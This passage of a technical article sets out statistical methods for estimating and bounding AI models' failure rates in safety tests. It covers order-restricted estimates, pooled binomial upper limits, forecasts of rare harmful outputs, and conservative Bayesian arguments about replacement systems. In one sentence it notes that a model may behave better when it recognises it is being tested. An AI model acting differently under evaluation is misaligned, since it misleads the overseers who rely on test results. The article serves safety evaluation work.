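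The second sum counts only neighbouring estimates that are in the wrong order, each pair in proportion to the gap between them. With λ = 0 the estimates are the raw rates, and with a large enough λ they are the isotonic rates. Fu and Narasimhan, in *Near Isotonic and Near Convex Regression*, credit the method to Tibshirani, Hoefling and Tibshirani (2011) and show how to fit it with the R package CVXR.

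Suppose model 1's raw rate is higher than model 2's by G. Lowering q1 by a small amount reduces the penalty at the rate λ, which is worthwhile until q1 is λ below its raw rate. Likewise, raising q2 is worthwhile until it is λ above its raw rate. The estimates are therefore x1 − λ and x2 + λ if G is more than 2λ, and otherwise both equal the average of x1 and x2. In a longer simple order, no estimate moves by more than λ either, so the evaluator can fix the largest possible change in advance.

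For the five-model example, λ = 2.4 percentage points gives estimates of 0%, 10.1%, 7.5%, 4.9% and 20%. Model 3's estimate doesn't change because the upward pull from model 2's estimate equals the downward pull from model 4's.

Choosing λ is difficult with few models. Minami describes a method based on Stein's unbiased risk estimate. It scores each λ by adding 2σ² for each distinct value in the fit to the fit's squared distance from the raw rates, then picks the λ with the lowest score. For two models in the wrong order, the score is 4σ² for keeping the raw rates, G²/2 + 2σ² for pooling, and more than 4σ² for any partial adjustment. The method therefore pools fully if G is less than 2σ and otherwise leaves the raw rates unchanged. An evaluator with two models should choose λ beforehand, as the largest change they are willing to make based on the assumed order.

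The data contain more information about λ when there are many settings. Minami proves that, with a well-chosen λ, the method has close to the best possible error for sequences that rise steadily except at a few sudden drops. The proof requires that the sequence not change too steeply near those drops. In his simulations, the method performed about as well as an estimator that was given the locations of the drops. The method is less useful to an evaluator with five models, but it could suit tests of one model at many levels of attack effort, where the failure rate might fall suddenly if a particular level triggers a safeguard.

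### Averaging and weighting by probability

Another option is to average the isotonic and raw estimates. When two models' observed rates contradict the assumed order, isotonic estimation removes the difference between them, while an equal average halves it. The average keeps three quarters of the reduction in error when the true rates are equal, and it raises the true reversal at which the method stops beating the raw estimates from 0.84 to about 1.7 standard errors. But the error still grows without limit as the reversal grows, because the average always moves the raw estimates halfway to the isotonic ones.

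An evaluator can instead let the data change the weight on the order. Suppose they give a 90% prior probability to model 1 being safer and 10% to the reverse, with a uniform prior over the pairs of rates in each case. After the test, they calculate the probability that the order holds and average the two sets of Bayesian estimates accordingly:

1. Start with a separate uniform prior for each model. After 5 and 3 failures in 40 runs, the probability that p1 ≤ p2 is 24.1%, and after 12 and 3 failures it is 0.53%.
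2. Turn these into odds, which are about 0.318 and 0.0053.
3. Multiply by the prior odds of 9. The order then has a probability of 74% after 5 and 3 failures, but only 4.5% after 12 and 3.

The evaluator keeps most of their confidence in the assumed order after a small reversal in the sample, but loses nearly all of it after a large one. The next table compares the resulting estimates for models 1 and 2, in that order, with those from the other methods. Nearly-isotonic regression uses λ = 2.4 percentage points. The method in the last row tests the order first and abandons it if model 1's raw rate exceeds model 2's by more than 1.645 standard errors.

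| Method | 5 and 3 failures | 12 and 3 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 12.5%, 7.5% | 30%, 7.5% |
| Isotonic | 10%, 10% | 18.8%, 18.8% |
| Equal average | 11.3%, 8.8% | 24.4%, 13.1% |
| Nearly-isotonic | 10.1%, 9.9% | 27.6%, 9.9% |
| Weighted by probability | 11.4%, 12.4% | 30.5%, 10.0% |
| Test first | 10%, 10% | 30%, 7.5% |

Probability weighting handles both samples sensibly, but it requires more assumptions than the other methods. The evaluator has to specify both how likely a reversal is and how large it might be. The uniform prior makes large gaps plausible in both directions, so it is a poor choice for two models that are probably almost equal. Overconfidence also remains dangerous, because an evaluator who starts out 99% sure of the order would still give it a 34% probability after seeing 12 and 3 failures.

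### Testing the order first

Testing the assumed order before using it gives little protection when samples are small, because the test has little power to detect a wrong order. If the model assumed to fail less often actually fails 7% of the time and the other fails 3% of the time, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 40 runs per model detects the reversal only about 21% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 360 runs per model. With that many runs, the raw rates are already fairly accurate, and even a correct order would hardly improve them.

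A longer order can also pass a test while containing reversals. One such test measures how far the isotonic estimate is from the raw rates. For the five-model example, the squared distance is 50 squared percentage points, or 2.6 times the pooled variance of 19.4. Five models with equal rates and normal errors would give an average squared distance of 5 − 2.28 = 2.72 times the variance. The sample is therefore consistent with the order, but it is also consistent with many sets of true rates that break the order by several points, so passing the test is weak support for the order.

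The test also makes the estimates less accurate in some cases. The next table gives the total risk for two models with normal errors, in units of σ². Here λ, half the standard error of the difference, is about 2.4 percentage points for 40 runs and failure rates near 5%.

| True gap in standard errors | Raw rates | Isotonic | Equal average | Nearly-isotonic | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
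| +1 (order right) | 2.00 | 1.76 | 1.86 | 1.78 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.72 |
| −1 (order wrong) | 2.00 | 2.24 | 1.64 | 1.94 | 2.45 |
| −2 | 2.00 | 5.04 | 2.27 | 2.63 | 2.99 |
| −3 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 3.50 | 2.95 | 2.49 |

When the true rates reverse the assumed order by one standard error, testing the order first is worse than always imposing it. The test restores the raw rates only in the samples where the observed difference is largest, and with a reversal of this size, much of that difference is noise. Testing does protect against very large reversals, because the test then nearly always rejects the order and the total risk returns to 2σ².

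Among the methods that use the order, the equal average has the lowest risk when the reversal is one or two standard errors, although at two the raw rates have even lower risk. If a much larger reversal is possible, nearly-isotonic regression is safer, because with this λ its total risk never exceeds 3σ², however wrong the order is. For a new model that might be far more dangerous than expected, that limit seems worth the small loss when the order is right.

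If the assumed order fails the test, the evaluator shouldn't use the same data to choose a new one. Trying several orders and keeping the one that fits best has much the same effect as ranking the models by their raw rates, because the best-fitting order tends to be the one that changes those rates least.

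## Upper limits and safety claims for a model thought to be better

To decide whether a model is safe enough to release, an evaluator needs an upper limit on its failure rate, because an estimate with low average error can still be too low. Knowing the order can reduce that limit, since runs of models that fail at least as often also provide evidence about the better model. But the limit depends on the order being true, so if the evaluator is only fairly confident that a new model is an improvement, much higher failure rates remain possible. The old model's record can be misleading even when the improvement is certain.

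### Losses that penalise underestimates

If a model fails 1% of the time, estimates of 0% and 2% have the same squared error. But a developer who believes the 0% estimate may release the model without safeguards, and 100,000 uses would then produce about 1,000 unexpected failures. Believing the 2% estimate leads at worst to some unnecessary precautions. When two estimates are wrong by the same factor in opposite directions, the low one has the smaller squared error. For a true rate of 1%, an estimate of 10% has 100 times the squared error of an estimate of 0.1%.

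Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss with adjustable asymmetry. For a true rate p and an estimate T, it is

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to T

A larger α puts more weight on rates near zero, so it penalizes underestimates more heavily. The small constant ε prevents an estimate of exactly zero from having an infinite loss when α is 1 or more. When averaging over several events, Parulekar and Liu also multiply each loss by a power of p, so that a tenfold error counts about the same for a probability of 10⁻⁵ as for one of 10⁻⁹.

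The next table compares tenfold errors in the two directions, ignoring ε.

| α | Cost of a tenfold underestimate, relative to a tenfold overestimate | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | Squared error |
| 1.5 | 1 | Neutral comparison of methods |
| 2 | 4.8 | Oversight of a product |
| 3 | 100 | Audit for catastrophic risks |

The last three uses follow Parulekar and Liu's suggestions, which allow an α of up to 6 for catastrophic risks.

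The choice of α can change which estimation method looks best. Parulekar and Liu tested methods for estimating how often a small language model ranks one particular token first, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. One method, QLD, recombines parts of the model's internal activations as if they were independent, and tends to overestimate. Their own method, GA-AMLS, approaches the rare event through a series of more common ones. It has less bias, but its errors vary more from token to token. Average losses over eight kinds of input were as follows.

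| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

With equal penalties, GA-AMLS does about as well as QLD or better. With α = 2, QLD does far better because it seldom produces the severe underestimates that dominate the loss. Two other methods, which search for inputs that trigger the event, often found none and returned zero. The results show how much the choice of loss matters, but these models are tiny by current standards, so the results don't show which method to use on a large model.

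An asymmetric loss of this type leaves an isotonic estimate of zero unchanged. Because it is a Bregman loss, the same isotonic rates fit the data best for every α, and model 1 in the five-model example still gets 0%. The best Bayesian estimate also remains the posterior mean. To raise the estimate, the evaluator needs a loss outside this class. For example, if each percentage point of underestimation is penalized 19 times as much as a point of overestimation, the best Bayesian estimate is the value that the true rate exceeds with probability 5%, which is the Bayesian counterpart of a 95% upper limit.

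### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the risk of rare failures using each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, this chance can sometimes be measured even when no sampled answer shows the behaviour.

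They forecast three quantities for a deployment with n queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries, and the behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − e1)(1 − e2) ... (1 − en)

where eᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. The aggregate risk can be high even when every individual probability is low.

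The method converts each elicitation probability e into a score, −ln(−ln e), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples, predicts that for many distributions the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit this line and extend it to the number of queries in deployment.

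Researchers tested forecasts of harmful chemical and biological instructions on models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a log-normal distribution fitted to all the queries. For aggregate risk, predicted from 1,000 queries, their error was 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal. The difference was largest for behaviour frequency, where their error was about 0.8 powers of ten and the log-normal's was between 3.3 and 4.0.

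The forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time. This is much better than the log-normal method's 72%, but an upper limit should be too low at most 5% of the time. The forecasts also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, so they don't account for attackers who adapt. They require elicitation probabilities, but many evaluators have only one pass or fail result per task.

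### Upper limits from pooled runs

When runs are recorded only as passes or failures, an evaluator can use the order to get a valid upper limit from more runs. If p1 ≤ p2 ≤ ... ≤ pk, each run of models j to k is at least as likely to fail as a run of model j. The evaluator can therefore add up the failures and runs of those models and calculate the exact binomial limit as if every run came from model j.

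To see why this is valid, suppose each run gets a random number between 0 and 1 and fails if the number is below its model's failure rate. Lowering every rate in the pool to pj while keeping the same numbers can remove failures but not add any, so the actual total is at least as high as a binomial total with rate pj. The limit rises with the number of failures, so the pooled limit is at least as high as one calculated from that binomial total. The second limit falls below pj in at most 5% of samples, so the pooled limit does too.

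Suppose five models have 60 runs each and none of them fails. With N runs in the pool, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in the pool | 300 | 240 | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| 95% upper limit | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

Without the order, every model would have an upper limit of 4.9%. The order lowers the limit most for the model believed safest, for which the isotonic estimate is least useful because it is biased downwards. The order doesn't lower the limit for model 5, since no other model is known to be worse.

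A model's pool can include any models known to fail at least as often, so the method also works with partial orders. If the evaluator knows only that a safety-trained baseline fails no more often than each of its four adaptations, the baseline still has a limit of 1.0%, but each adaptation keeps its own limit of 4.9%.

Pooling can also raise the limit if the other models fail often. In the five-model example, model 1 has no failures in 40 runs and a limit of 7.2%. The whole family has 17 failures in 200 runs, which gives a pooled limit of 12.5%. Both limits are valid, but the evaluator has to choose between them before seeing the data. Pooling is a good choice only if the other models probably have very low failure rates too.

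If the evaluator calculates both limits and reports the lower one, the error rate can exceed 5%. Suppose two models each have a true failure rate of 5.2% and are each run 60 times. The limit from model 1 alone is below the true rate in 4.1% of samples and the pooled limit in 4.8%, but the lower of the two is below it in 7.3%. An evaluator who wants to choose a pool after seeing the results can divide the allowed 5% error among the possible pools. With five pools at 1% each and no failures in 300 runs, the limit for model 1 would be 1.5% instead of 1.0%.

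The runs must also be independent across models. If all five models are given the same 60 tasks, and on each task they either all fail or all succeed, the other four models add no information and the correct upper limit for model 1 is still 4.9%. An evaluator who plans to pool runs should therefore draw separate tasks for each model from the same set.

### A false order invalidates the limit

If model 1 is actually the most dangerous, pooling its runs with those of the other models can make its upper limit too low. Suppose its true failure rate is 3%, the other four models have rates of 0.1%, and each model has 60 runs. The pooled limit for model 1 is then below 3% whenever the five models together have three failures or fewer. This happens in 85% of samples, although the limit is supposed to be wrong in at most 5%. A limit from model 1's own 60 runs would never be below 3%, because even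 with no failures it is 4.9%.

Such reversals do happen, as AISI's supply-chain tests showed, and they are especially hard to notice when nearly every run passes.

Adding a safety margin to the pooled limit protects against small reversals in the assumed order. Suppose the evaluator is sure only that no other model's failure rate is more than δ below model 1's. Each pooled run then has a failure probability of at least p1 − δ, so the pooled limit is valid for p1 − δ, and adding δ makes it valid for p1. With no failures in 300 runs and a margin of 1 percentage point, the limit for model 1 is 2.0%, still less than half the limit from its own runs. The evaluator must choose the margin from other evidence because the test is too small to provide it.

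### Intervals around isotonic estimates

Treating each block of the isotonic estimate as one large sample repeats the mistake of choosing the lower limit after seeing the data, because the data determine which models are in the block. For two models that each have a true failure rate of 5.2% and 60 runs, an upper limit for model 1 calculated this way is too low in 7.3% of samples.

The bootstrap can do even worse. In the five-model example, model 1 had no failures in 40 runs, so no resample of those runs has any either. The isotonic estimate for model 1 can't exceed its raw rate, so it is zero in every resample, which makes the upper limit zero too. In tests on normally distributed data, *Confidence interval estimation of population means subject to order restrictions* found that three common bootstrap intervals also "fail rather badly". Park, Kalbfleisch and Taylor (2014), in *Confidence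 Intervals Under Order Restrictions*, report that intervals from large-sample theory and likelihood-ratio tests also behave poorly for ordered normal means, particularly when some of the means are close together. Related AI models often have similar failure rates, so this case matters most here.

For normal data with a simple order, it is safe to centre the usual interval on the isotonic estimate without narrowing it. By Kelly's result, the isotonic estimate's error is no more likely than the raw rate's to exceed any given size, so this interval contains the true value at least as often as one centred on the raw rate. Hwang and Peddada (1994), in *Confidence Interval Estimation Subject to Order Restrictions*, proved similar coverage results for simple orders and several partial orders, but they also note that coverage can fail for tree orders. With enough variants, the baseline's isotonic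 estimate is pulled down so far that an interval of fixed width around it misses the true value most of the time.

The main method for small binomial samples comes from Max Morris's 1988 paper on bioassays. It calculates the limits one dose at a time, using the limit already found for the neighbouring dose. Oron and Flournoy (2017), in *Centered Isotonic Regression*, base their intervals for dose-response studies on Morris's formula and report good coverage. They also cite an earlier argument that the bootstrap is inadequate for this problem. An evaluator should use their software rather than program the formula from Morris's paper, because the printed version contains an error. In *morrisCI*, Oron corrected the error with Morris's approval and reproduced the paper's example.

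The pooled limit is simpler than these intervals and needs only a binomial calculator. But it can be much too high for a model in the middle of the order, because a single very unsafe model at the end adds failures to every pool.

### Partial confidence that a new system is better

Engineers who replace safety-critical software face a similar problem. They may have years of experience with an old system and good reasons to think its replacement is better, but few tests of the replacement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, ask how high the new system's expected failure rate could be, given only what the assessor can justify. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a few beliefs rather than a complete prior distribution. The method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and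 gives the worst result.

Let A be the old system and B the new one, and suppose the assessor has confidence c that B fails no more often than A. In the simplest case, A's failure rate is known to be pA and B hasn't been tested. With probability c, B's failure rate is at most pA. With probability 1 − c, it could be anything up to 1. The expected failure rate of B is therefore at most

c × pA + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − c(1 − pA)

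If pA = 0.1% and the assessor is 90% sure that B is an improvement, the upper limit on B's probability of failure is 10.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% chance that B isn't an improvement, in which case B might fail every time.

A few tests are enough to rule out a system that always fails. The next table shows the same method applied to 40 runs of B, none of which failed.

| Confidence that B is no worse | Worst case without tests | Worst case after 40 clean runs |
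|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.1% | 0.78% |
| 90% | 10.1% | 0.20% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.10% |

After 40 clean runs, the worst prior for the doubtful case puts the failure rate at about 3%. A system with that rate is bad enough to raise the average but still has a fair chance of passing all 40 runs. With 90% confidence in the improvement, 40 clean runs reduce the worst case by a factor of 50, far more than raising confidence from 90% to 99% would without any tests.

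The worst case never falls below pA, however many tests B passes, because the assessor's beliefs allow B to be exactly as good as A and passing tests cannot rule that out. The method can therefore support the claim that B is about as safe as A, but not that it is safer. Uncertainty about A raises the worst case. If the assessor is only 99% sure that A's failure rate is at most 0.1%, and 90% sure of the improvement, the worst case before testing rises from 10.1% to 11.1%.

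### Why the old system's distribution is an optimistic prior

If an assessor has a complete probability distribution for A's failure rate and is certain that B is no worse than A, they might use that distribution as the prior for B. Littlewood and colleagues prove that the result is optimistic after B passes its tests, even though the prior seems cautious because it gives B no credit for any improvement.

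For example, suppose A's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, and B is certain to be no worse. This leaves open at least two possibilities. In the first, B always has the same failure rate as A. In the second, B has the same rate as A if A's is 0.1%, but a rate of 3.2% if A's is 10%.

| | B the same as A | B sometimes better than A |
|---|---|---|
| B's possible failure rates | 0.1% or 10% | 0.1% or 3.2% |
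| Expected rate before testing | 5.05% | 1.65% |
| Chance that the worse B passes 40 runs | 1.5% | 27% |
| Expected rate after 40 clean runs | 0.25% | 0.78% |

The second B is better than the first before testing but looks three times worse after both pass 40 runs. A system that fails 10% of the time almost never passes 40 runs, so if the first B passes, it almost certainly has the low rate. Passing is weaker evidence for the second B, because a system that fails 3.2% of the time often passes too. Using A's distribution as the prior for B assumes that if B is bad, it is bad enough for the test to detect.

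The general worst case has the same form. Let x be B's failure rate and n the number of clean runs. B's expected rate after the tests is at least S if the average of

(x − S)(1 − x)ⁿ

over the prior is zero or more. Setting the derivative to zero shows that this function rises until x reaches z = (1 + nS)/(n + 1), and then falls. The assessor is certain that B's rate is no higher than A's. To make the average as large as possible, the worst prior therefore sets B's rate equal to A's when A's is below z, and equal to z when A's is higher. The assessor can then find the largest S for which the average isn't negative. In the example above, z is 3.2%.

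In one of the paper's scenarios, A's failure rate has a beta distribution with parameters 0.9 and 900, which has a mean of about 0.1%. The assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. The table compares B's expected failure rate under the two approaches after different numbers of clean tests.

| Clean tests of B | A's distribution as prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0999% | 0.0999% |
| 1,000 | 0.0473% | 0.0500% |
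| 10,000 | 0.0083% | 0.0138% |
| 100,000 | 0.0009% | 0.0026% |

The two agree before testing, but after 100,000 tests the worst case is almost three times as high. The worst case keeps falling towards zero, unlike when A's rate is known exactly, because the distribution includes the possibility that A's failure rate is far below its average.

Hariri and colleagues suggest that an older version's results can serve as prior evidence about a newer one. Even if the newer version is certainly at least as safe, using the older version's distribution as its prior can underestimate the newer version's expected failure rate after it passes some tests. The pooled upper limit avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for every pair of failure rates that fits the order, regardless of how the evaluator's prior relates the two rates.

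If the assessor isn't certain that B is better than A, the worst case stops falling at some point. With a similar distribution for A and 99% confidence in the improvement, it never goes below 0.001%, the 1st percentile of A's distribution. With 90% confidence, it never goes below about 0.01%, the 10th percentile. The worst prior puts all the doubt about the improvement on the cases where A's failure rate is lowest, so that B is never very safe.

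### Different reasons to expect an improvement

The argument above uses a single number for confidence in an improvement, but different kinds of evidence support different claims. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the method to several of these claims. It also replaces the expected failure rate with the probability that the rate is below a required bound, which is closer to what a regulator asks for.

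The case for believing that one system is better than another is strongest when it is the same system with a safety monitor added. It then fails no more often by construction, as with an output filter, although Salako and colleagues leave a small doubt because the monitor itself could cause failures.

Evidence that B comes from a better development process is weaker, because it concerns the systems that process produces in general. B may be an unusually poor result of a good process, or A an unusually good result of a worse one. The belief that a newer AI model is safer because its developers have improved their safety training rests on this kind of evidence. If a system has had known faults repaired, confidence that it is better should depend on how often similar repairs have made systems worse.

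The two situations can also be two environments for the same system. Suppose tasks fall into several types, the system fails on a share rᵢ of the tasks of type i, and type i makes up a share wᵢ of all tasks. The overall failure rate is then Σ wᵢrᵢ. If testers include more of the types on which the system fails most, the failure rate in the test is at least as high as the rate in use, so an upper limit on the test rate also applies to the rate in use.

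This argument requires the failure rate on each type of task to be the same in the test and in use. The condition fails if an AI model behaves better when it recognises a test, or if attackers find new types of task. Littlewood and colleagues mention a famous case in which a similar argument failed. Engineers reused the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, which turned out to be a more demanding environment for that component.

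Sometimes testers can judge which tasks are difficult only from experience with earlier systems. Salako and colleagues argue that such experience supports a weaker claim, that the expected failure rate is no higher in use than in the test. The system's actual failure rate may still be higher in use.

They also distinguish between two ways of stating confidence. An assessor may be 90% sure overall that B is no worse than A, in which case all the doubt could fall on the cases where A is very safe. Or the assessor may be 90% sure both when A is very safe and when it isn't. The second statement rules out the worst prior described above but needs more evidence. Salako and colleagues report that such differences, which an informal safety argument could easily miss, can substantially change the final confidence in B.

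### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

One objection is that these worst cases are implausible. If an assessor is 90% sure that a replacement is better, it won't fail every time even if the assessor is wrong, and a system that has passed 100,000 tests is probably better than its predecessor. Littlewood and colleagues accept that some of their results are too conservative to be useful, but they attribute this to how little the assessor has claimed. Their remedy is to justify stronger claims.

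In the examples, the claim that most reduces the new system's worst-case failure rate is that the old system may have no faults at all. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the new system, B, improves on the old one, A, and 99% sure that A's failure rate is at most 0.1%. After 10,000 tests without a failure, B's worst-case failure rate is 0.1%. If the assessor also gives A a 50% chance of never failing, B's worst-case rate falls to 0.004%. Giving A that chance may be reasonable for a simple protection system in a power plant, but it is hard to defend for a language model, whose failures can depend on the exact wording of a request. Evaluators of AI models will therefore usually have to rely on a probability distribution for the old model's failure rate.

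Choosing c is also difficult. Littlewood and colleagues say that their numbers are only illustrations and that they know of no case of an assessor stating such a confidence as a number. For repaired software, they suggest that 50% may be a cautious choice, since repairs help more often than they harm. An evaluator of AI models has less reason to consider 50% cautious, because a new model usually differs from the old one by far more than a few repairs.

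Even when the worst case is too pessimistic to report, Littlewood and colleagues recommend calculating it to see what a more optimistic claim assumes. Suppose an old model is known to fail 0.1% of the time, its successor has passed 40 runs, and an evaluator wants to claim that the successor's expected failure rate is at most 0.15%. By the worst-case calculation, this claim holds under every prior consistent with the evaluator's beliefs only if the evaluator is at least 95% sure that the successor is no worse than the old model.
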